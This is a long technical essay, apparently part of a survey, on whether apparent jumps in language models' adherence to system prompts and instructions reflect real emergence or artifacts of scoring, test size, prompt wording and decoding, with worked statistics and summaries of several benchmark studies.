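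Eliav's experiment with up to 160 rules shows how extreme this can become. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of responses when there were 10 rules, 75% when there were 20, 24% when there were 40 and none when there were 80. If failures were independent, the first three figures would correspond to an average adherence per rule of about 99.4%, 98.6% and 96.5%. A decline of 3 points per rule thus becomes a decline of 70 points. (These results pool system prompts with user messages.)

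All five of Eliav's models scored between 0% and 2% at 80 rules. Eliav varied the number of rules rather than model size, but a scaling study that used 80 rules and the same scoring method would show the same floor effect. A model that followed each rule 95% of the time would score under 2%, while one at 98% would score 20% and one at 99.5% would score 67%. Researchers would see scores near zero and then a steep climb, even though the models had followed nearly all the rules throughout.

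### Do rules fail independently?

These calculations assume that breaking one rule does not make a model more or less likely to break another. *SWE-IF* (2025), a benchmark of instructions for writing code, makes the same assumption when it attributes the rapid decline in its all-or-nothing scores to multiplication. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *When Instructions Multiply*.

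They attached between one and ten compatible rules to each of 216 writing tasks and checked every rule by program. They then tried to predict how often six models would obey all the rules at once. One method multiplied the success rates that each rule had when it was the only one in the prompt. Its predictions were off by an average of 21 percentage points with five rules and 34 with ten. The other method multiplied the success rates measured with the other rules present, and it was off by only 4 and 2 points. (The 2-point error is less impressive than it sounds, because scores with ten rules are low. In one comparison, responses obeyed all ten only 21% of the time.)

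Multiplication therefore describes the scoring well, but only if p is the rate of adherence to a rule when all the rules are in the prompt. Adding rules can lower p. In a similar test on code, Gemini 1.5 Pro obeyed a limit on line length 99% of the time when it was the only rule and 20% of the time alongside five others. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 97% and 2%. The study included small and large models but was not designed to compare sizes, and it presented the rules along with the task instead of isolating the system role.

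A jump in an all-or-nothing score can partly reflect a real improvement, which complicates the claim that such jumps are a mirage. Suppose a small model follows each of eight rules 90% of the time in isolation but only 60% of the time when given all eight, while a large model follows each 95% of the time in isolation and 93% of the time when given all eight. The all-or-nothing score rises from 2% to 56%. Part of that rise comes from multiplying the per-rule rates, but part comes from a real improvement in handling several rules at once. Testing one rule per prompt would miss this improvement, but measuring per-rule adherence in the full prompt would show it as a rise from 60% to 93%.

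Per-rule scores can also change sharply, at least when researchers vary the number of rules. Kutomanov describes IFScale, a benchmark in which models write a business report that must contain between 10 and 500 specified words, and the score is the share they include. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly flawless up to a critical number of words and then deteriorated quickly. GPT-4.1's score fell linearly, and GPT-4o's fell exponentially. Multiplication can't explain the sharp drop for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because IFScale scores each word separately.

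In his own experiment, Kutomanov tried to make the rules as independent as possible. Each rule tells GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. If each rule applied once and errors were independent, the same performance would score about 15% on an all-or-nothing measure.

### When the compliance margin crosses zero

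Compliance with even a single rule can jump because of how software turns probabilities into text. The compliance margin is the log-probability of a compliant response minus that of the default response, under the same prompt. In the earlier French example, the instruction raised the margin from −3 to −1, judging by the first token alone. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, the answer stays English at −1 and even at −0.01, then turns French once the margin passes zero. The change is more gradual under sampling. If there are only two possible responses, the chance of the compliant one is 1/(1 + e^−margin), which is 27% at −1, 50% at 0 and 73% at 1.

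With greedy decoding, then, adherence on any one question is a step. A benchmark averages over many questions, and their margins differ. Suppose that the margins follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Each margin can be written as m + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable, and it is positive when Z is greater than −m/s. Because the normal curve is symmetrical,

adherence = P(margin > 0) = Φ(m/s)

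where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The same rise in the mean margin then has very different effects depending on the spread:

| Mean margin (m) | Adherence if items are alike (s = 0.5) | Adherence if items vary (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 31% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 98% | 69% |

To go from 10% to 90% adherence, the mean margin must rise by about 2.56 × s. If every tenfold increase in parameters raised the mean margin by 1, this rise would take a 19-fold increase in model size when s is 0.5, and an increase of more than 100,000-fold when s is 2. Most people would call the first change sudden and would hardly notice the second.

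The sharpness of a curve therefore depends on how alike the test items are. Thirty easy questions that all test "answer only in French" will probably have more similar margins than questions that test a mixture of languages, word limits and personas. Two teams could test the same models and disagree about whether steerability is emergent because one wrote a more varied probe set.

The normal distribution is assumed only for convenience. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) gives a general form, where a thresholded score is the probability that some underlying continuous score exceeds a cutoff. If the underlying score is the same for every item and rises with the logarithm of model size, the thresholded score jumps from 0 to 1. Zhao also shows that if performance on easy items gets worse while performance on hard ones gets better, the average may look flat and then rise suddenly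 when performance on the easy items stops declining. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) used a continuous metric and found these opposing trends on some multiple-choice tasks before accuracy rose sharply.

The spread may also change as models grow. If the mean margin and the spread both doubled from 1 to 2, adherence would stay at 84% even though the average preference for complying had become much stronger. An adherence curve alone can't separate changes in the mean from changes in the spread.

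### Why smooth loss doesn't locate the jump

Wei and colleagues had considered much of this argument in their 2022 survey, which found that loss improves before ordinary scores do. But on the three tasks that required written answers, the loss curve also had an "elbow" where the score began to rise sharply, and exact-match scoring can't cause a bend in the loss.

On three multiple-choice tasks, one of which had only 32 questions, the loss improved for wrong answers as well as right ones, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The log-probabilities of right and wrong answers separated only at a certain model size, and accuracy rose there. This helps explain why loss is a poor guide to where accuracy will jump, because loss tracks only the right answer, while the model's choice depends on the gap between right and wrong answers. In the case of a system prompt that asks for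 French, a larger model might give a French answer a higher log-probability just because it writes better French. If the English answer gains equally, the compliance margin does not change.

Wei and colleagues still found jumps when they rescored written answers with metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words in an answer with those in a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues respond in an appendix that scores on these metrics also rise steeply as errors fall. BLEU takes a geometric mean of the match rates for sequences of one to four words, so an answer with no matching four-word sequence scores zero however many single words it gets right. So a metric can give partial credit and still jump while the model's error rate falls smoothly.

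Even if adherence to each rule improved smoothly, a jump in the all-or-nothing score would be hard to forecast, because small errors in predicted adherence per rule become large errors in the score. With eight rules, a forecast of 90% adherence per rule implies a score of 43%, but if the true figure is 85%, the score is only 27%. Harada and colleagues had a similar problem when extrapolating to ten rules. A statistical model fitted to prompts with up to nine rules was off by an average of 3 percentage points, but one fitted to prompts with up to five was off by 15. Extrapolating from small language models to large ones would add uncertainty about how adherence per rule changes with model size.

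Steep scoring does not easily explain the results of either of the two studies that first reported sudden instruction following. In Google's FLAN experiment, instruction tuning lowered the accuracy of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A pass-or-fail metric can hide a small gain on a question, but it can't turn that gain into a loss. In Anthropic's Winogender test, the researchers calculated the correlation from pronoun probabilities, so neither multiplication nor greedy decoding could have produced the threshold at 22 billion parameters. However, the correlation has a limitation of its own.

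## How many prompts, wordings and model sizes does a claim of emergence need?

The case that emergence is an artifact rests on small tests as well as steep scoring. If a small model follows a system prompt 5% of the time, a test with few prompts will often record no successes, and a researcher may conclude that the model can't follow it at all. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as a problem of resolution, the smallest difference a test can detect, which is one divided by the number of items. They compare it to estimating a coin's chance of heads from two flips, where the only possible estimates are 0%, 50% and 100%.

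### Zero successes out of twenty

Suppose a test has n prompts and the model complies with each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it never complies is

P(no successes) = (1 − p)^n

A model with a true adherence of 5% has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of scoring zero on a 20-prompt test. If adherence doubles from 1% to 2% to 4% over three model sizes, all three models will score zero on such tests about a quarter of the time. The graph would then show a flat line even though adherence had quadrupled.

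The same formula gives the range of rates compatible with a zero. By convention, a rate is compatible if it would produce a zero at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper limit of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The table compares 20 prompts, 100 prompts and the 541 prompts of IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions.

| Prompts | Chance of no successes if true adherence is 5% | Highest rate compatible with no successes | 95% margin near 50% adherence |
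|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 14% | ±22 points |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3% | ±10 points |
| 541 | almost 0% | 0.6% | ±4 points |

The last column is 1.96 times the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), a formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for pass-or-fail scores. It fails badly for a model that never succeeds, because setting p to 0 gives a margin of 0, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show this happening on a real benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools. They recommend two other methods, the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one. For 0 successes out of 20, both give an upper limit of about 16%. (This is a little above 14% because they allow for error in both directions.)

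Small tests can be enough to rank models. Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, removed 64–82% of the prompts from benchmarks including IFEval and still ranked 66 models almost as before. But a claim that a weak model lacks an ability depends on telling whether it scores 0% or 3%, which is much harder than ranking models that differ widely.

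### More arithmetic problems for GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the resolution argument by giving GPT-3 models extra arithmetic problems, which took little work to add because the answers are easy to check. They kept the all-or-nothing accuracy score, and even the smallest model scored above chance. A larger test was therefore enough to reveal the ability without a change of metric.

Their graph of these results uses a logarithmic scale, on which the distance from 0.1% to 1% equals the distance from 10% to 100%. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects that this makes the curve look smoother than it is, since accuracy on longer answers still rises from below 10% to nearly 100% by the largest model. This is a fair objection about how sharp the rise is, but it doesn't address whether the small models had any ability.

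### Sampling until a response passes

A program can write endless arithmetic problems, but good system prompts take more work. Instead of writing more prompts, researchers can sample more responses to each one. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced PassUntil, which samples responses to a question until r of them pass. If this takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and usually gave up after about 100,000 attempts, so the method can detect pass rates of around one in 100,000.

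Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters and tested them on tasks that included writing code, identifying films from emoji and reasoning about dates. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test had pass rates on the order of one in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with size. If loss follows a power law, the reasoning behind the all-or-nothing calculation implies that the pass rate should be roughly exp(−cN^−α), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants. A graph of log(−log(pass rate)) against log N should then be a straight line. The results for models up to 1.5 billion parameters fell close to such lines, and Hu and colleagues used those lines to predict the largest model's scores.

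The best prediction came from fitting a separate curve to each question. It gave a pass rate of 5.987% on code, and the actual rate was 5.990%. The same method was less accurate on the emoji task, where it predicted 0.31% and the actual rate was 0.26%. This is good evidence that some apparent jumps are predictable, although the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest.

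Better resolution did not make every ability predictable. Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks in which the model had to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples. On five, improvement accelerated as the models grew, so a straight line fitted to the small models would have underestimated the larger ones. On the other three, some of the smallest models never passed, even with 100,000 attempts. However, each task had only 20 questions, so the shapes of the curves are uncertain.

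PassUntil also tends to overestimate low pass rates when r is 1. If the true rate is 1%, 1/K averages about 4.7%, because an occasional early success gives a very high estimate. If the true rate is 50%, the average is 69%, a much smaller relative error. This bias can make small models look better than they are and the curve look too flat. Setting r to 2 or more and using the estimate (r − 1)/(K − 1) avoids it. The bias doesn't affect the finding that small models sometimes pass.

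No study in this group used system prompts, but PassUntil could be adapted to them by also running the test without the system prompt. Suppose a small model told to answer only in French does so once in 10,000 attempts. This would show that the model can produce French, but not that the instruction had any effect. If it answered in French only once in 50,000 attempts without the system prompt, the instruction would have made French five times as likely. Such an effect would be useless to a developer, but it would mean that steerability was not entirely absent.

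### A thousand questions under one instruction

Drawing more responses reduces only one source of uncertainty. Miller divides the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from randomness in the responses:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / n

If the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, even unlimited resampling removes only two-thirds of the variance. Only adding questions reduces the remaining third. In this example, greedy decoding leaves the variance as high as drawing one random response per question does.

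The choice of instruction also adds uncertainty to tests of system prompts. A researcher could ask 1,000 questions under "answer only in French" and report adherence of 50% with a margin of error of 3 points. That margin applies only to this instruction in this wording. It doesn't cover other languages, word limits or personas, or even "reply in French, whatever language the user writes in". Anthropic's study of moral self-correction had this limitation because it used a single request for fairness.

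Statisticians call such groups of related items clusters. Miller gives a formula for the standard error that accounts for how strongly scores within a cluster agree. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the uncorrected one. The test was therefore about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions.

A common approximation shows what this means for system prompts. If each instruction has m questions and ρ is the correlation between scores under the same instruction, then

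effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose ρ is 0.3, an invented but plausible value, and a researcher can afford 1,000 responses:

| Design | Effective sample size | 95% margin near 50% adherence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 instructions, 50 questions each | 64 | ±12 points |
| 100 instructions, 10 questions each | 270 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 instructions, 1 question each | 1,000 | ±3 points |

Testing a single instruction cannot show how much adherence varies between instructions. Miller's formula then gives a standard error of about zero, because the deviations from the average cancel out within the only cluster. The formula is also unreliable with few clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, it produced intervals that were too narrow when data were scarce, and they recommend a Bayesian model of the clusters instead.

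Researchers can estimate differences between scores more precisely by comparing them question by question. Measuring steerability already requires running each question with and without the system prompt, and a study of model size can give every model the same questions. If two models each follow about 50% of 541 prompts, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 6 points when researchers treat the scores as independent. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, a paired comparison reduces the margin to about 4 points.

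### How much does wording matter?

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured the effect of small changes to IFEval prompts. Their benchmark, IFEval++, adds nine "cousins" to each of the 541 original prompts. Three rephrase the prompt, three add a compatible but irrelevant requirement, and three slightly change the task or requirement, such as asking for a blog post of around 450 words instead of at least 400. They tested 46 models of many sizes and scored responses as pass or fail. The requirements were in the user's message.

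The main score, reliable@10, counts a prompt as a success only if the model passes all ten versions. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but only 78.4% of the groups of ten. Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, passed 58.0% and 22.2%. Some of this difference between the models comes from all-or-nothing scoring. But if the other versions were as hard as the originals and failures were independent, Qwen3-0.6B would have passed all ten only 0.4% of the time. It did much better because it tended to pass or fail related versions together, so ten versions of one prompt provide less evidence than ten unrelated prompts.

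Rewording alone had a smaller effect, but it still affected the small model more. When success required passing both the original and one rephrased version, GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% to 93.3%, while Qwen3-0.6B's fell from 58.0% to 47.5%, a loss of nearly a fifth of its successes. A test with a single wording may therefore be least dependable for small models, and a claim of emergence depends on showing that small models lack the ability. Some scaling studies do vary the wording, as Farajidizaji and Raina did with three versions of their contrary instruction.

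Dong and colleagues also checked whether these differences were just random variation between responses. Llama 3.3 70B passed 92.1% of the original prompts. That fell to 85.6% when all ten random responses to the same prompt had to pass, and to 71.0% when the model had to pass all ten cousin prompts. Repeating the same prompt would have missed much of the model's unreliability, although some cousins were also harder than the originals.

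In a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for responses of different lengths, from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600 words" to "at most 610 words" could make many previously successful prompts fail. A study that tested only one word limit might therefore misjudge how large a model must be to follow such limits.

The system prompt also affected results, even though it did not contain the requirements. Dong and colleagues tried six system prompts, including each model's default, three personas and one that encouraged the model to follow instructions. Some personas lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%, and the encouragement didn't help. One persona substantially reduced the reliability of Qwen3-8B but had little or no effect on Llama 3.3 70B. Comparing these two models under that persona alone would have overestimated the difference between them.

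### Gaps between model sizes

More prompts and wordings make each point on a scaling graph more accurate, but only more model sizes can show what happens between the points. Suppose adherence follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, rising from 10% to 90% over a fivefold increase in parameters centred on 30 billion. Models with 10 and 100 billion parameters would score about 5% and 96%, but a sudden step anywhere between them could give the same two scores. Testing models with 20 and 45 billion parameters would distinguish the two cases, because the smooth curve predicts scores of about 25% and 75%, while a single step would leave each model near 5% or 96%.

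*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* cites three-digit addition as a striking example of a jump. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%. The rise from 8% to 80% took a 13-fold increase in size, and it was slower than the earlier rise when measured by the odds (the number of right answers for each wrong one). The odds grew about sevenfold per doubling of size between the first two models and less than threefold per doubling between the last two.

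*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) makes the same criticism of the original emergence studies, some of which had only about five models spread over several orders of magnitude. It used many more pretrained models and found smooth S-shaped curves on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. The researchers could often predict where performance would rise from models that scored only slightly above chance. However, they plotted performance against general capability, as measured by other benchmarks, and predictions based on training computation were much worse. Performance that rises smoothly with capability could still jump abruptly as models get larger. The study also used models without instruction tuning, so it did not test system prompts.

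The survey of emergent abilities reports that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed leaderboard scores for 4,569 models on six benchmarks, including IFEval, which tests instruction following, and found no sharp transition on any of them. IFEval scores even declined among the largest models. But the analysis fitted smooth curves, which are poorly suited to detecting a step, and pooled models from many developers. If adherence jumped at 3 billion parameters in one family and at 30 billion in another, the pooled average could rise gradually even though both jumps were real.

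Anthropic's eight models are unusually informative because they belong to one family and are close together in size. The threshold on the pronoun test falls between two models that differ in size by less than a factor of two, whereas the models on either side of the FLAN threshold differ by more than a factor of eight.

### Differences too large for sampling error

Chance can create an apparent jump as well as hide a small ability, especially when researchers search through many results. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families. A few of the close to 90,000 combinations may look like emergence by luck, so researchers have good reason to repeat the test on new prompts before reporting a jump.

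Sampling error can't explain a large difference on a large and varied test. Suppose one model follows a system prompt 10% of the time and the next follows it 50% of the time, with 2,000 prompts each. The standard error of the difference is 1.3 points, so the gap is about 30 standard errors. Even if clustering reduced the effective sample to 50 prompts per model, the gap would be almost five standard errors. Adding more prompts probably wouldn't change it much. The gap might still depend on all-or-nothing scoring or on how the two models were trained, and a second training run of the same model might give a different score.

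## What do log-probabilities of compliant responses show?

A larger probe set makes an adherence score more precise, but it can't recover information that the scoring has discarded. If researchers have access to log-probabilities, they can use them to detect changes that leave the text the same. But log-probabilities can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to following instructions.

### Compliance margin and steering shift

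Let q be the user's question, s the system prompt and y a response of T tokens. The log-probability of the response is the sum over its tokens:

L(y | s, q) = log p(y₁ | s, q) + log p(y₂ | s, q, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | s, q, y₁, …, y_(T−1))

For this calculation, researchers feed the model a finished response and read off the probability it assigns to each token in turn, so they can score a French answer even if the model would almost never produce it.

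Now take a compliant response c and the default response d. In this notation, the compliance margin is:

M(s) = L(c | s, q) − L(d | s, q)

The steering shift is the change in this margin when the developer adds the system prompt:

S = M(s) − M(no prompt)

Rearranging the terms shows what the shift measures:

S = [L(c | s, q) − L(c | q)] − [L(d | s, q) − L(d | q)]

The shift in the margin is the prompt's effect on the log-probability of the compliant response minus its effect on that of the default response. A larger model's better French can raise the margin, but it does so with and without the prompt, so it cancels out of the shift.

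Suppose that three models of increasing size all have a margin of −4 without the prompt, which makes the English answer about 55 times as likely as the French one. The prompt then has these effects (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Margin without prompt | Margin with prompt | Steering shift | Greedy adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −4 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | −4 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Large | −4 | +1 | 5 | 1 |

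The shift grows by 2 at each step, and the prompt multiplies the odds of a French answer by 2.7 in the small model, 20 in the medium one and 148 in the large one. Greedy decoding changes the answer only when the margin passes zero, so someone who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that the prompt has no effect on the small and medium models.

Adherence also depends on the starting margin. If the medium model had started at −2 instead of −4, the same shift of 3 would have made it answer in French. Two models can therefore be equally steerable but differ in adherence because one has a stronger default.

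### Amplifying the system prompt

One way to look for hidden shifts in real models is to amplify them and see whether behaviour changes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, do this with a method they call system prompt strength. For every token, they run the model twice, once with the developer's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then add a multiple of the difference between the two sets of logits:

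p_α = softmax(z_sys + α(z_sys − z_def))

With α = 0, this is ordinary decoding. In a choice between two tokens, the sum inside softmax cancels, so the new margin is M(s) + αS, with S measured against the default prompt. Applied to the worked example, α = 1 changes the margins from −3, −1 and +1 to −2, +2 and +6. The medium model now answers in French, while the small one would need an α above 3. (For whole responses the formula is only approximate, because the sums differ once the two texts diverge.)

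Dong and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3.1 32B. For IFEval, they moved the constraints into the system prompt and kept the pass-or-fail scoring. They report that α = 1 raised strict accuracy by 5.2 points on average and helped models with low baselines most, but their main results do not support either claim. The five gains average 3.1 points, and more than half of the total comes from Llama, which rose from 71.8% to 80.3%. Qwen2.5 7B had the lowest baseline, 63.8%, but gained only 1.2 points.

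The claim about low baselines holds up better across different wordings of the system prompt. With five wordings of the same constraints, Qwen2.5 7B gained between 1.2 and 11.6 points, and it gained most with the wording that had worked worst. Comparing model sizes with only one wording could therefore give almost any ranking of the gains.

Another of their tests gives much clearer evidence of a hidden signal. The researchers used system prompts to instruct each model to play a student who was good at mathematics or one who struggled, then measured how many problems it solved.

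| Model | Good student, α = 0 | Struggling student, α = 0 | Good student, α = 1 | Struggling student, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 88% | 89.5% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92.5% | 91% | 90% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95% | 94.5% | 96.5% | 44.5% |

Under ordinary decoding, the system prompt must already have been pushing all three models towards wrong answers, but too weakly to change most of the text, so they seemed to ignore the instruction to struggle. Amplifying a difference of zero would have changed nothing, and if amplification had simply damaged the models, the good students would have got worse too.

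The effect also depends on which prompt serves as the baseline. When a system prompt restricted Llama 3.1 8B to one field, such as medicine, the model refused only 18% of off-topic questions under ordinary decoding. Amplification against the default prompt raised this to 61%, but the model then accepted only 73% of legitimate questions, down from 99%. When Dong and colleagues instead used a baseline prompt that described an overly helpful assistant, the model refused 44% of off-topic questions and still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. Because a steering shift is always relative to a baseline, a study that compares model sizes must use the same baseline throughout.

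### What amplification shows about scale

These experiments show that a model can fail an adherence test even when the system prompt has shifted its probabilities in the right direction. They don't show that the shift grows evenly with model size, as it does in the worked example. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* tests only three sizes from one family, none below 7 billion parameters, and reports what the models wrote rather than the shifts in probability. In the mathematics test, the 14-billion-parameter model responded more strongly to amplification than the other two.

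In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) gave two small Qwen2.5 models the system prompt "answer only in French" and increased their attention to it. (Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one.) Adherence rose from 31% to 94% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 84% to between 94% and 100% in the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The 53-point gap between the models almost disappeared, so poor French was not the main cause of the smaller model's failures. The boost also made the models begin to echo the instruction. Because it changes the computation inside the network, it may do more than enlarge a shift that was already there.

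Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, also found that the smallest model improved the most. They combined the difference between logits under the system prompt and logits under a neutral prompt with a small trained component that scores each candidate token for adherence. On a five-point scale marked by another language model, Qwen2.5 1.5B improved from 3.25 to 3.95, Llama 3.2 3B from 3.81 to 4.23 and Llama 3.1 8B from 3.91 to 4.32. The trained component may account for much of the improvement, and the smallest model comes from a different family than the other two.

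Even if a small model has a hidden shift, a developer may not be able to use it. Dong and colleagues found that α = 2 left four of their five models with lower strict accuracy on IFEval than ordinary decoding. *DIAL* (2026), which trains a small add-on to imitate this kind of amplification, defines an adherence level a as a weighted mixture of the distributions with and without the instruction:

p_a ∝ p(without)^(1−a) × p(with)^a

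If the baseline is the same, this is the same formula with a = 1 + α. Levels between 0 and 1 weaken the instruction, and levels above 1 strengthen it. The add-on's scores for expressing a concept, such as Shakespearean style, rose steadily with the level, but the amplified text it imitates became less coherent above level 2. The small model in the worked example would need a level above 4.

Part of the problem is that a change in log-probability depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, not on their size. If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, its log-probability rises by 6.9, more than the large model's entire shift in the example, yet the token is still almost certainly a bad choice. Mu and colleagues therefore added a plausibility threshold to their version of the method to exclude tokens that are very unlikely under the ordinary prompt.

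### Persona answers cut off at zero

Miehling and colleagues, whose steerability index compares yes-or-no answers with and without statements of principle in the system prompt, came close to measuring the steering shift. Their study covers 32 traits and attitudes, such as agreeableness and appetite for risk. To get each answer, they subtract the log-probability of "no" from that of "yes". For a statement that suits the persona, this difference is a compliance margin. (For one that doesn't, the sign is reversed.)

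The index uses only the sign of each question's margin. If a margin moves from −4 to −1, the answer is still "no" and the question adds nothing to the index. The index is graded only because some margins start closer to zero than others and change sign sooner. If the default is strong on every question, a moderate shift on all of them could leave the index at exactly 0.

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now of historical interest. With one steering statement, the average index towards the positive end of each trait was 0.05 for IBM's Granite 7B, 0.12 for Granite 13B, 0.10 for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and 0.23 for the larger Phi-3-medium. The two Llama models, both with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.22 and 0.24. The larger model was more steerable in both the Granite and Phi pairs, but the Llama models were about twice as steerable as Granite 13B despite being smaller.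 Towards the negative end, the two Granite models were almost equal, at 0.16 and 0.15. More statements usually increased steering, although they sometimes reduced it for Phi-3-medium.

Dong and colleagues later ran the same benchmark on Qwen2.5. With one statement, the combined score for both directions was 0.60 at 7 billion parameters, 0.69 at 14 billion and 0.76 at 32 billion. With five statements, it was 0.85, 0.92 and 0.92. The scores seem to rise gradually with model size and level off sooner when the prompt is more explicit. But a more detailed table in the same paper gives 0.77 for the smallest model with one statement. By that figure, the one-statement score would not rise from the smallest model to the largest.

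### One French answer among thousands

Yes-or-no questions have the advantage that there is only one compliant answer. A request for French has an enormous number of them, and the probability of compliance is the sum over the whole set:

P(compliance) = Σ p(y | s, q), over all compliant responses y

Suppose a model is told to answer in French and does so 60% of the time, spread evenly over 1,000 phrasings, and otherwise gives one stock English answer. Each French answer has a probability of 0.06%, compared with 40% for the English one, so the log-probability margin between them is about −6.5. The margin between all the French answers combined and the English one is +0.4. The first figure could make the model seem almost never to comply, although it complies 60% of the time.

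The reference answer can also favour some models over others. If GPT-4 wrote the reference, a model trained on GPT-4's outputs may assign it a high probability because of its style. Scoring several compliant and several default answers reduces this risk. Researchers can also score only the token where compliant and default answers first differ, such as "Le" or "The", but a French answer can also begin with a name or a number.

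Length also complicates comparisons, because each additional token lowers a response's total log-probability. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman et al., 2025) measured how well models adapt to a task description and examples, using one model size from each of three families and no system prompts. For the pretrained version of Gemma 3 12B, the average negative log-probability was about 4 for short numerical answers and 928 for one set of written opinions. These totals mainly reflect text length.

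An instruction to "answer in under 20 words" therefore starts with an advantage, because the compliant response is shorter than the default one. The steering shift removes this advantage by scoring the same two responses with and without the prompt. Dividing by the number of tokens is a common alternative, but it can hide the effect of a system prompt. A prompt asking for French may matter mainly for the first few words, because a model that has started in French is likely to continue in French with or without the prompt. If the whole shift of 3 comes from the first word of a 100-token answer, the average is only 0.03 per token.

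Xiang's measurements support this concern. He fed models pairs of different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, and tracked the difference in their internal activations. In the deeper layers of trained models, this difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^−0.6, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. Between tokens 16 and 1,024, it fell 12-fold. Models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The language of a long answer probably persists because the model's earlier words are part of its input, so most of the evidence about the instruction is in the opening.

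Researchers can avoid reference answers by grading what the model writes. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had another model score responses from 0 to 4 for how well they expressed a concept, with and without a steering prompt. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.39 on broad personality goals without the prompt and 2.41 with it. This method allows any wording and gives partial credit. But it grades only the decoded text, so an instruction that left the text unchanged would show no effect. The scores also depend on the grader, and the study compares three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters rather than a range of sizes.

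### When both probabilities rise

The log-probability of a compliant response is the smoothest of the three measures and the easiest to misread. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues show why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They tested pretrained models from five families, including eight sizes of Pythia, on multiple-choice questions from twelve benchmarks, without system prompts.

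For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues started with the log-probability of the correct option, converted it to a probability, divided that by the total probability of all the available options, and marked the question right if the correct option had the highest probability. At each step, they checked how closely the result correlated with training compute. On a set of school science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the first step. That share fell to about 40% after the division, and marking answers right or wrong reduced it further.

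Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options removed most of the predictability, because the result also depends on the wrong options. With more training computation, the correct answer usually became more probable, but so did the wrong ones. Among questions where the correct answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude. If the correct answer has a 40% share among four options, the model is right when the other three have 20% each and wrong when one of them has 50%. The Brier score, which made some jumps disappear in Schaeffer's 2023 study, did not restore the predictability because it also depends on the wrong options.

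The same thing can happen with a system prompt that asks for French. Suppose that as models grow, the log-probability of a French answer rises from −30 to −20, while that of an English answer rises from −26 to −16. A graph of the French answer alone shows progress, but the compliance margin, which is the difference between the two, stays at −4. Using the margin avoids this mistake, but it is harder to forecast because it depends on two quantities instead of one.

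Instruction tuning and RLHF add another complication because they tend to concentrate probability on a few responses. In Anthropic's pronoun test, for example, longer RLHF pushed nearly all the probability onto one gender. Sorensen and colleagues compared pretrained models with their developers' further-trained versions. In all 50 comparisons of Gemma and Qwen models on multiple-choice and similar tasks, the further-trained version gave the actual answers a lower log-probability.

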